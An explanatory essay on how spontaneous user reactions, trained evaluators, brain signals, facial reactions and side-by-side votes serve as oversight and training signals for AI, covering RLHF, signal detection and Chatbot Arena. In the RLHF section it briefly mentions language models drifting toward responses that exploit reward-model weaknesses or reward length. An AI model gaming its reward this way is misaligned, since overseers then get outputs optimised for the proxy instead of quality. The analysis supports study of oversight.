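# Spontaneous human reactions and trained human judgment as oversight signals for AI

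## Spontaneous reactions and trained judgments: what is being compared

AI developers learn about their systems' mistakes from two broad kinds of human response. A spontaneous reaction is a response that a person gives without preparation or careful evaluation. It may be involuntary, like a frown at a robot's mistake, or voluntary, like a tap on a thumbs-up button. A trained judgment is a deliberate evaluation by someone an organisation has selected, instructed or given practice for the task, usually using written criteria. Developers use both to measure how well a system works and to train it further, but the two can conflict on the same output.

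When the British consumer organisation Which? asked several chatbots about flight disruption, Microsoft's Copilot answered that travellers always have a right to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed. Anyone stuck at an airport would be glad to read this, but it is false. A two-hour delay, for example, gives no right to a full refund.

Suppose a delayed passenger reads this answer and taps a heart. The log records a 1 for the response instead of a 0. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) coded the hearts that people gave to Meta's chatbot this way in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The 1 does not show whether the passenger liked the news, the tone or the speed. Suppose instead that the passenger asks whether the rule holds for a delay of only two hours. This follow-up is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that gives evidence about quality but was not meant as a rating.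 It suggests that the first answer left something unresolved and hints at what that was, but it does not supply the correct rule.

A trained fact-checker would leave a fuller record. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity wrote benchmark answers to 22 questions and scored chatbots' repeated responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Under these criteria, the refund answer would fail on factuality because of the word "always", and the checker could write down which delays do qualify. This takes much longer than leaving a heart, which takes a second; Full Fact's team had spent ten weeks putting the same questions to the chatbots every day.

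### Training and deliberation

The passenger and the fact-checker differ in two respects at once. The fact-checker has training, and the fact-checker also takes time. These can come apart:

| | Quick | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | A user taps a thumbs-up | A crowdworker checks an answer with ample time and a set of sources |
| **Trained** | A specialist senses at a glance that something is off | A specialist scores an answer against a rubric |

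Most comparisons of users with experts contrast the top left cell with the bottom right. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed chatbots' answers about the news, so their work belongs in the bottom right. If such assessors catch more errors than people giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the reason may be their training or the time they had. An experimenter can find out which by using the other two cells. A crowdworker who did as well as a journalist, given the same hour and the same sources, would be much cheaper to recruit.

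"Trained" also covers more than one kind of preparation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on oversight interfaces, distinguishes overseers who are experts in the subject from those who have learned to detect AI failures. An aviation lawyer can know the refund rules without ever having rated a chatbot, and an experienced rater may know the rubric but not the law.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate, which means an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it. By that definition, a heart reaction is not oversight, but it can be used for oversight once somebody collects it and acts on it.

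A signal that people can give without training may still need a trained machine to interpret it. Nobody has to learn how to have a brain response to a robot's mistake, but electrodes pick up voltages, and a decoder has to turn those voltages into an estimate of disapproval. Han and colleagues took a similar step even with heart reactions, training a classifier on one million examples to predict how likely a response was to receive one. Developers therefore put some of the effort they save by not training people into building and checking a decoder, which makes errors of its own.

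### From a human signal to a changed system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually use human opinions to change a chatbot. They first fine-tune a language model on example answers written by people. They then collect two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, since most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

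Liu and colleagues discuss a pair of responses from PRISM, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. A person asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and recommended checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer.

To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

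$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point gap raises it to about 73%, and a two-point gap to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scoring rule that makes people's actual choices most probable. Only gaps between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would leave the chances unchanged, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

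The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters and trains it on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. One pass through the data gave better results than several.

The meaning of the score depends on what the raters were responding to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. In the South African pair, for example, the preferred answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious. A single choice cannot show which of these qualities the rater was responding to. If longer answers tend to win across the dataset, the reward model can learn to reward length.

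Users give hearts to individual responses, so there are no pairs to compare. The reward can instead be the classifier's estimated probability that a response will receive a heart.

For the final step, developers commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\text{average reward} - \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{original model})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the original's, and $\tau$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift toward responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the pairs.) The penalty limits how far the model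 moves, but it does not correct flaws in the raters' preferences. If raters consistently liked the refund answer, this procedure would make the model produce more answers like it.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

The number of errors an evaluator catches is not enough to judge their skill, because an evaluator who objects to everything catches every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose that researchers describe overseers with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell good from bad separately from the readiness to object.

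The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of flawed outputs to which the evaluator objects. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound outputs to which the evaluator objects as well. Writing $z$ for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, sensitivity ($d'$) and response threshold ($c$) are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

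An evaluator with 80% hits and 30% false alarms has $z(H) = 0.84$ and $z(F) = -0.52$, so their sensitivity is about 1.37. Their threshold is about −0.16, and the negative value indicates a slight lean toward objecting. A more reluctant evaluator who objects to only 50% of the flawed outputs and about 9% of the sound ones has the same sensitivity, about 1.37, but a higher threshold of 0.68. The reluctant evaluator misses far more errors but is just as able to tell flawed outputs from sound ones. An evaluator who objects to flawed and sound outputs equally often has a sensitivity of zero, however many errors they catch.

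The best threshold for objecting to a statement depends on the setting, and one that suits film recommendations would be dangerously high for drug doses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the threshold based on how common errors are and how much a missed error matters compared with a false alarm. If one statement in twenty is false and both mistakes matter equally, an evaluator should object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a false statement as from a true one. If a missed error matters 19 times as much as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to one.

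Training can change sensitivity, threshold or both, and a researcher who reports only hits cannot tell which has changed. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-generated images from photographs. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, with no statistically significant shift in threshold. The analysts had unlimited time per image both before and after the lesson, so the comparison varies their training but not their opportunity to deliberate. An earlier course that Chen and colleagues tested on face portraits raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5, so the trainees had partly just become more inclined to call a face fake.

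Effort alone also cannot raise sensitivity beyond a certain point. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can act only on cues that reach them, that they notice and that they interpret correctly. Full Fact found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. A viewer who knows neither city has no cue to react to. Watching the clip for longer will probably not help, but looking up its source might.

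### Random and systematic error

Spontaneous reactions are plentiful, and their number can make up for one kind of error, random error. Different people make random errors in different places, so the errors largely cancel. Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether an answer is correct, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

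Now suppose the answer is flattering but false, such as the promise of a refund, and its appeal lowers each voter's chance of being right to 40%. With 11 voters the majority is right about 25% of the time, and with 101 voters about 2%. The voters now share a systematic error, so adding voters makes the wrong verdict more likely. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out both halves of this result in 1785.

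The rate at which voters agree shows how consistent they are but not how often they are right. On a question with two possible answers, two people who are each independently right 60% of the time will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and so will two people who are each right only 40% of the time.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 101 voters reduces the variance of the result only about as much as averaging nine independent voters would. Even a much larger crowd could not do better than ten independent voters.

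Han and colleagues found a systematic error of this type in their million examples. Users rarely give hearts to a response that declines a request, even when declining is right, and the classifier learned to give valid refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

A shared rubric should reduce the random differences between trained judges, but they will all tend to overlook whatever it leaves out. Han and colleagues make a related complaint that expert annotators' guidelines may not reflect what everyday users care about. That objection is fair when the question is what people want, but it has much less force when the question is, for example, whether an airline owes a refund.

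### What counts as the right answer

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which outputs are flawed. Researchers establish this ground truth in several ways, each of which has a weakness.

Researchers can plant the errors themselves. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes test items that mix a known number of unsupported statements with true ones. This makes the answer key certain, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones AI systems produce unaided, and people who know they are taking a test may look harder than they would at work. The number of planted errors is also small. Someone who finds all five has a hit rate of 100%, for which $z$ is infinite, so analysts add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives a score of 5.5 out of 6.

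Researchers can check computer code with automatic tests, which are quick and do not depend on anyone's mood. But the tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and this method does not work for essays or travel advice.

Later outcomes are closer to what people care about. If the passenger had claimed the refund, the airline's reply would have been informative. But outcomes take time and have many causes. Han and colleagues looked at whether new users were still active in their second week, and cautioned that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than hearts. Retention is also a poor guide to truth, since a user may keep returning to a chatbot without discovering its errors.

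That leaves expert consensus, which is often the only option for contested or open-ended questions. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 political claims, which treated the verdicts of PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers as the correct answers. Results also depend on how experts grade the answers. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* puts ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the 2024 UK election at 78%, with the caution that other ways of assessing accuracy would give different results. Langer and colleagues note that for fairness there may be no fact to find until someone chooses a standard. Two competent judges with different standards can therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

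Expert consensus has another drawback when the experiment compares experts with ordinary users. If the experts' verdict defines the right answer, a user who disagrees counts as wrong even when the user has noticed something the experts missed.

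## Brain signals and facial reactions to mistakes

Someone who watches a robot arm reach for the wrong object usually reacts before saying anything. The brain's electrical activity changes within a fraction of a second, and the face often moves soon after. Most researchers who collect such reactions work with robots or game-playing programs, because these systems make mistakes at definite moments and in view of a person.

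### From a brain response to a reward

When a person perceives a mistake, their brain produces a response that neuroscientists call an error-related potential. It appears as a brief dip in electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded this response from people watching a software agent play simple games, such as finding its way through a maze. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and the game notified the recording software of each move so that the researchers could extract the 0.8 seconds of brain activity that went with it.

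A single snippet is mostly noise, so Xu and colleagues separately averaged the snippets that followed correct moves and those that followed wrong ones to get a typical waveform for each. Their decoder uses both waveforms to estimate whether a new snippet contains an error response. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the decoder rates a randomly chosen wrong move as more error-like than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. The decoder scored 0.89 in the maze, and its lowest score across three games was 0.77.

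A closer analysis of the maze covered 12 people. On average, the decoder recognised 73% of wrong moves (the hit rate) and mistook 30% of correct moves for wrong ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. Sensitivity ranged from about 0.4 for the weakest participant's recordings to about 1.9 for the best participant's. These figures reflect both the person and the decoder, so a low one may mean that the person missed errors or that the response was too faint to read from outside the skull.

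Calibrating the decoder requires recordings in which somebody already knows which moves were wrong, and each game took a participant less than 15 minutes. This is somewhat circular, since a developer who knows which moves are wrong can put that knowledge straight into the reward. Xu and colleagues therefore calibrated the decoder on an easy game and used it on a different one. After calibration on a game of catching falling eggs, it scored 0.81 in the maze, not far below the 0.89 it reached with maze recordings. After calibration on a game of steering a cursor to a target, it scored only 0.69.

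Developers can also train a decoder on other people's recordings instead of calibrating it to each user. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained the decoder for each of 12 people on data from the other 11. As a rough guide to accuracy, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), who used the same dataset earlier in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, reported 70% to 90% for most people and barely better than chance for some.

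The last step turns the decoder's estimate into a reward. Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that the observer perceived an error at step $t$. In the November 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues used

$$r_{\text{brain}}(t) = 0.5 - p_t, \qquad r_{\text{total}}(t) = r_{\text{env}}(t) + \alpha\, r_{\text{brain}}(t)$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the task and $\alpha$ is the weight of the brain signal. If the decoder gives a 90% probability that the observer saw an error, the brain term is −0.4, and a weight of 0.3 lowers the robot's reward for that step by 0.12. A probability of 50%, which gives no indication either way, leaves the reward unchanged.

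The brain term matters most when the task reward is sparse, meaning that the robot is rewarded only for finishing the job. An untrained robot almost never finishes, so it learns little from that reward, but it can learn from an observer's reactions at every step whether it is on the right track. Xu and colleagues needed about 2,070 reactions per person when they collected one for every move during training. They cut this to about 500 by having people watch 20 games beforehand and fitting a model of which moves each person approved of. The agent then learned from the model's scores, which were given less weight as training went on so that wrong labels would do less harm. Training was about 2.25 times as fast as without brain signals.

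### The robot-arm experiments

Kim and colleagues used a harder task than a maze, in which a simulated arm with seven joints had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal. They trained the arm with the sparse reward alone and then with five different weights on the brain signal.

| Weight of brain signal | Success rate (± standard deviation) | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
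| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so a standard deviation of 0.45 around a mean of 0.37 is close to the largest possible, 0.48. The individual results must have been mostly close to 0 or 1. Anyone who trained the arm once with the brain signal and once without it could easily have seen the opposite of the average result.

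A wide spread does not rule out a real difference between averages, because an average becomes more precise as results accumulate. The standard error of the gap between 0.22 and 0.37 is about $0.59/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent results behind each average. With five results it would be 0.26, so a gap of 0.15 would be very weak evidence of a real difference. The gap would need about 60 results on each side to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kim and colleagues do not report how many results are behind each row, and they chose 0.3 as the best of five weights after seeing how all five did, which biases its score upward. However, all four of the lower weights beat the sparse reward, and in a further test the arm learned faster with nearly all of the 12 people's decoders. The fall from 0.37 to 0.14 at the highest weight would need only about 22 results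 on each side to reach the same threshold. These results suggest that a little of the brain signal may help the arm and that too much probably hurts it.

The collision results fit Kim and colleagues' account less well. They conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but average collisions rose at 0.1 and 0.2 and hardly fell at 0.3. Collisions were rarest at 0.5, where the arm also succeeded least. They suggest that weighting the feedback heavily made the arm overcautious.

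A more serious problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The brain recordings came from a public dataset of 12 people who had observed a different robot, and Kim and colleagues replayed them during training. They describe streaming the snippets to the decoder in sequence, but give no rule for pairing error responses with the simulated arm's bad movements. Without such a rule, the brain term would carry no information about what the arm had just done. Even with one, the experiment would show only that an arm can learn from a signal as noisy as a decoder's output, not that it would learn from people's reactions to its own movements. Xu and colleagues' study is older and used much simpler games, but its participants watched the moves that their brain responses were used to judge.

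The group's other results make the best weight hard to determine. In the earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues found that the success rate late in training was 0.39 with the brain signal, 0.00 with the sparse reward, and 0.54 when the designers also rewarded the arm for staying close to an ideal path. That work used $1 - p_t$ as the brain term, which gives the arm some reward even for a probable error. In a thesis on the same task, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the best results with 0.7. A developer with a new robot would have to search for the weight again, and would need some other measure of success to do so.

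### Brain signals and image generation

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, applied the idea to generative AI. Their interface is intended for people who cannot easily speak or type, such as patients with the motor neuron disease ALS, but the ten participants were healthy. Each participant read a text prompt, looked at an image generated from it and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". A decoder previously trained on a large collection of EEG recordings predicted these ratings with 80.68% accuracy.

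That figure applies to clear-cut cases. Participants rated every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the trials in which the two ratings disagreed. They also used only the brain activity from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. This keeps finger movement out of the data, but for a person who cannot press a button, there is no press from which to time the window.

If the interface's decoder estimates a less than 50% chance that the viewer is satisfied, a second AI model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt. The image generator then tries again, up to a limit of five rounds. The share of images that satisfied the viewer rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with the open model Stable Diffusion XL. Viewers recorded their satisfaction by hand, so decoder errors could not inflate these figures.

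Zhang and colleagues compared the final image only with the first one, not with the result of plain regeneration or of the same loop of criticism and rewriting without the brain signal. Extra attempts help by themselves. If a second image from GPT-4o had the same 65% chance of satisfying the viewer as the first, and the two were independent, at least one would do so 88% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since a generator that fails on a prompt once will probably fail on it again, and somebody would still have to pick out the good image. The rewriting model also received the image and the original prompt, so it could correct a wrong number of ice cubes without any information about the viewer's reaction.

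The authors argue that quality rose steadily from round to round, and they take this as a sign that the brain signal was guiding the process. But a loop that rewrote every prompt five times without the signal might well show the same rise. The system uses the brain signal to decide whether to continue or stop, so the signal is useful if it stops the loop at the right time. To measure that, an experimenter would have to compare this loop with one that stops at random and one that stops when the viewer gives a simple yes.

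### Facial reactions and the verification question

Cameras are less intrusive than electrode caps. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot that monitors a person's facial reactions while working with them, and tested it live with 28 people.

Detection has two phases. In the first, software tracks the movements of facial muscles and classifies each moment as a possible reaction to an error or not. If more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction, and the robot was moving at the time or had stopped less than three seconds before, the robot pauses. It can also pause after an ambiguous remark if a language model judges that the person may be responding to a mistake. In the second phase, the robot checks by asking something like "Is everything going according to plan?" It never asks directly whether it has made an error,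 because that might suggest to the person that it has. If the person says that all is well, the software temporarily raises its threshold for responding to facial reactions.

Facial reactions therefore determine only when the robot asks, and the person still judges whether it made a mistake. People could also report an error aloud at any time. Stiber and colleagues gave 14 participants this robot and another 14 a version that relied only on spoken reports. All of them built a bench with the robot and then directed it in packing food and office supplies into boxes. The robot made planned mistakes, such as handing over the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts among the office supplies.

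In assembly, the robot that watched faces detected errors after 8.98 seconds on average, compared with 11.22 seconds for the robot that did not. In packing, the delays were 4.78 and 6.74 seconds. Faster reading of faces explains only part of the gain, because people who worked with the first robot also spoke up sooner, after 9.77 seconds in assembly and 4.04 seconds in packing, compared with 11.22 and 6.74 seconds with the other robot. In packing, detection through reactions took 5.44 seconds, no faster than the spoken reports. A robot that asks how the task is going may encourage people to report problems.

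The robot detected 38.5% of errors in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task from implicit reactions, and the rest from spoken reports. Some of the implicit reactions were speech, so facial reactions alone accounted for about 23% and 46% of errors. The combined detection rate was 100% in both tasks, but it covers only errors that participants said they had noticed, and the study excluded anyone who noticed none. A wrong pipe that went into the bench without anyone realising would not have counted as a miss.

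Stiber and colleagues also did not report how often the robot paused when nothing was wrong. Participants seem to have taken such pauses well, and some felt the robot was behaving like a teammate, but they might be less patient over a full working day.

### Reading the faces of strangers

A robot that has just met someone must rely on what it has learned from other people's faces. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for detecting bystanders' reactions to failure. Participants watched 30 short videos, ten of robots failing, ten of people failing and ten in which nothing went wrong. Infrared cameras on a neckband recorded their chins and cheeks. One model reconstructed the whole face from these images, and another used the reconstruction to decide whether the person was reacting to a failure.

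With usable data from 25 participants, the model was 65.8% accurate on people who were not in its training data. Features from an ordinary camera gave 60.6% accuracy. About 58% of the frames were neutral, so always predicting "no failure" would have been about 58% accurate.

Accuracy rose to 84.7% when Parreira and colleagues trained the model on 5% of a person's own data and tested it on the rest. This suggests that reactions differ considerably between people and that a short calibration is worthwhile. The size of the gain is doubtful because the researchers drew the 5% at random from the same recordings. Many test moments therefore came within a second or so of a training moment, while the person was watching the same video, and the model could do well by recognising the moment. Calibrating on one day's videos and testing on different videos the next day would be closer to what a robot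 needs.

Results from public competitions are less encouraging. In the ERR@HRI challenges, teams try to detect errors in recordings of people interacting with robots. For the 2025 challenge, Cao, Parreira and colleagues assembled 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant (*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, 2025). Human coders marked 414 errors from the system's perspective, such as interrupting the user or failing to answer. They separately marked 224 moments when the user broke in to correct something, which counted as errors from the user's perspective.

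The organisers' own model used facial expressions, head movements, voice and transcribed speech. On 20 test conversations it caught 39.5% of the system errors and raised 163 false alarms, about eight per conversation. It caught 29.0% of the errors from the user's perspective, with 97 false alarms, even though the definition of these errors included an outward sign of objection. Its accuracy on this second task was 97% when measured on short fixed windows, but 97% of the windows contained no error, so a model that never reported an error would have scored about the same. Nine teams registered, and two submitted models, both of which beat the organisers'.

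The 2026 edition moved from the laboratory to people's own webcams. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) supplied videos of 45 people watching failures and a few uneventful scenes. The organisers' baseline reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on uneventful scenes) of 0.504, where guessing would give 0.5. In a second task, viewers watched clips that stopped before the outcome, and models had to judge from their faces whether they expected a bad ending. The baseline's AUC was 0.564. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one task, so higher scores are possible. Still, the baseline results show how little a standard image classifier gets from an unfamiliar face in ordinary lighting.

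### Errors that people do not report

If people's brains and faces reacted to mistakes they never mention, those signals could catch errors that questionnaires miss. The evidence is strongest for mistakes that people notice but keep to themselves. One of Stiber and colleagues' participants had not planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it, and did so only when the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. Detecting a facial reaction and then asking the person about it is a good way to overcome this reluctance.

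People may also notice an error but have no time to report it. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to mark each move of a maze agent as right or wrong by pressing a key. The workers correctly marked 41.5% of the wrong moves when moves came 1.5 seconds apart, and 14.1% when they came half a second apart. Leaving out trials in which people had answered for fewer than half of the moves raised these figures to 53.4% and 21.6%. The brain decoder's 73% is much higher, but it came from different people, and the workers' figures count a key not pressed in time as a failure. The comparison shows that rapid button-pressing is a poor way to collect judgments, but not that the workers' brains had registered the errors they failed to mark.

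*Are You for Real?* (Moshel, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people can perceive differences between real and AI-generated faces without being aware of them. A decoder could tell the two apart using viewers' EEG, while people who judged the faces outright did poorly. The University of Sydney, where the research took place, reported figures of 54% for brain activity and 37% for people's own identification of the fakes.

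This result is weaker than it sounds. An accuracy of 54% is only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the two figures came from different groups of people. The decoder also learned from labelled examples which pattern of activity went with a fake, whereas viewers had to decide for themselves which faces were fake. Generated images differ slightly from photographs, so the visual system will respond to them slightly differently, and a decoder can use that difference even if no part of the brain has classed the face as fake. The viewers also tended to call real faces fake and fake faces real, so they could apparently sense a difference but misread what it meant.

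(The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' decoder. Satisfying and unsatisfying images also look different, so it may partly have been reading what was on the screen.)

Psychologists have also argued over whether people can detect lies unconsciously. When people explicitly judge whether someone is lying, they are right about 54% of the time, according to Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis. Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, proposed that people pick up on more than they can consciously report. Their participants watched interviews with suspects in a staged theft, then sorted words about lying or honesty. The participants' response times appeared to separate liars from truth-tellers better than their explicit verdicts did.

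Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed the data in 2015 and found no evidence of accurate lie detection. A difference between two averages can be statistically significant even when the distributions overlap too much to classify individual suspects. Levine and Bond had already replied in 2014 that direct and indirect measures give similar results when compared against the wider literature. A related claim, that people detect lies better after a period of distraction in which the unconscious can work on the problem, also failed to replicate. Moi and Shanks (2015) found no significant advantage in two experiments with a total of 226 participants.

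Building an oversight system on bodily reactions to errors that people don't consciously notice would be rash. Franz and von Luxburg's objection also applies to brain decoders in general. A difference in average waveforms is interesting to neuroscientists, but developers need to know how often the decoder is right about a single response to a single output.

### When no usable reaction occurs

These signals depend on the person noticing the error, and a stranded passenger who does not know the refund rules will not react to a mistaken "always". Omissions are also harder to detect. In the maze, Xu and colleagues' decoder was right about 77% of wrong moves into a new square and 72% of the occasions when the agent wrongly stayed where it was. The gap is small, but people watching the maze could see that the agent had not moved, whereas a chatbot user has nothing on the screen to react to when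 the answer leaves out the one exception that matters.

An action can also surprise an observer without being wrong. An error-related potential follows a departure from what the observer expected, so an observer with mistaken expectations will respond to the wrong things. If the chatbot had told the passenger the real refund rule, the passenger might have frowned at the true answer. Cao and colleagues kept two sets of labels because a robot can do exactly what its designers intended and still confuse the user. The problem hardly arises in the maze, because anyone can see the way to the exit. The more an AI system knows that its overseer does not, the more often its good actions will surprise the overseer.

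Reactions may also fade as people get used to a system. Someone who expects dropped pipes has little reason to react to another. The experiments were too short to show whether this happens. Participants spent less than 15 minutes on each of Xu and colleagues' games, about 50 minutes with Stiber and colleagues' robots and an hour and a half in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory. Stiber and colleagues warn that reactions may change as people revise their idea of what the robot can do. A decoder calibrated in the first week might then misclassify a bored operator as satisfied.

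Long text makes it hard to time brain signals, because a decoder must be given the second of the recording to analyze. In all the brain experiments, a move in a game, a robot's action or a button press marked that moment. A chatbot's 500-word answer has no such marker. Nobody records when the reader reaches a wrong word such as "always", and the reader may skip it or notice the error only two paragraphs later, when another sentence contradicts it. Eye tracking could show when the reader looked at the word, but not when the reader began to doubt it.

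## Side-by-side votes, and the gaze, pointer and hesitation behind them

A vote between two chatbot answers avoids the timing problem that long text creates for brain signals, because the voter reads as much of each answer as they like and then clicks once to judge the pair as a whole. Voters need no training, and nobody controls how carefully they think, so they may do anything from reading every line to glancing at the layout.

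### How a comparison site scores models

On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site. The visitor then picks a winner, declares a tie, or rejects both answers by choosing "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, to limit the influence of reputation. Its public log for April 2023 to August 2024 contains 1.8 million votes on 129 models.

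The site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the votes, much as developers fit a reward model to pairs of answers. It reports the scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger model has ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point gap means it should win about 64% of the time. Two models that have never been paired can still be compared through their results against others.

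The scores are purely relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) calculates ratings from the log by counting both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, so two excellent answers have the same effect on the ranking as two useless ones. If two chatbots both told the stranded passenger that a refund is always due, the more pleasantly worded answer would probably win. A voter can object to both only by choosing "both are bad", and has to know that the claim is false to do so.

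### Voters' rising standards

Chen and colleagues used the fourth button to find out whether people have become harder to please. They kept only models that had not changed, such as dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. In their model of a vote, a person rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

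where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities the person perceives and $r$ is the lowest quality they will accept. If the two models stay the same and rejections rise, then people are demanding more, or they are reading more closely and finding more flaws, or something else has changed, such as the prompts or the website.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in each of fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend. Voters became more willing to object, which looks like a lower response threshold, but their ability to tell the stronger model from the weaker one didn't change.

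Part of the change came from existing voters becoming harsher. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and among those who judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. (A "voter" here is a network address, so an office or household may count as one person.) Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make the next vote harsher, so voters' standards seem to change slowly.

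The most plausible alternative explanation is that prompts got harder, since people who learn what chatbots can do may ask them for more. Controlling for the prompts' language, topic, difficulty and length lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. But the log contains no prompt text, and the estimate for prompts that many people had submitted was too imprecise to help (1.61, with a standard error of 0.96). The trend also comes from many overlapping pairs, most of which voters judged for only a few months. Among the few pairs with votes over at least six months, it was 1.10. I therefore trust the direction of the change more than its exact size.

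Rising standards make it risky to treat complaints as evidence about a product. The site-wide share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the later month would have scored about 78% against a typical one from the earlier month. A developer who tracked rejections of each unchanged model separately would have concluded that 17 of 18 had got worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by estimating it from other unchanged models and subtracting it, which cut the average trend for the 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their data end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards kept rising at this rate as models became far stronger.

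### One score per model

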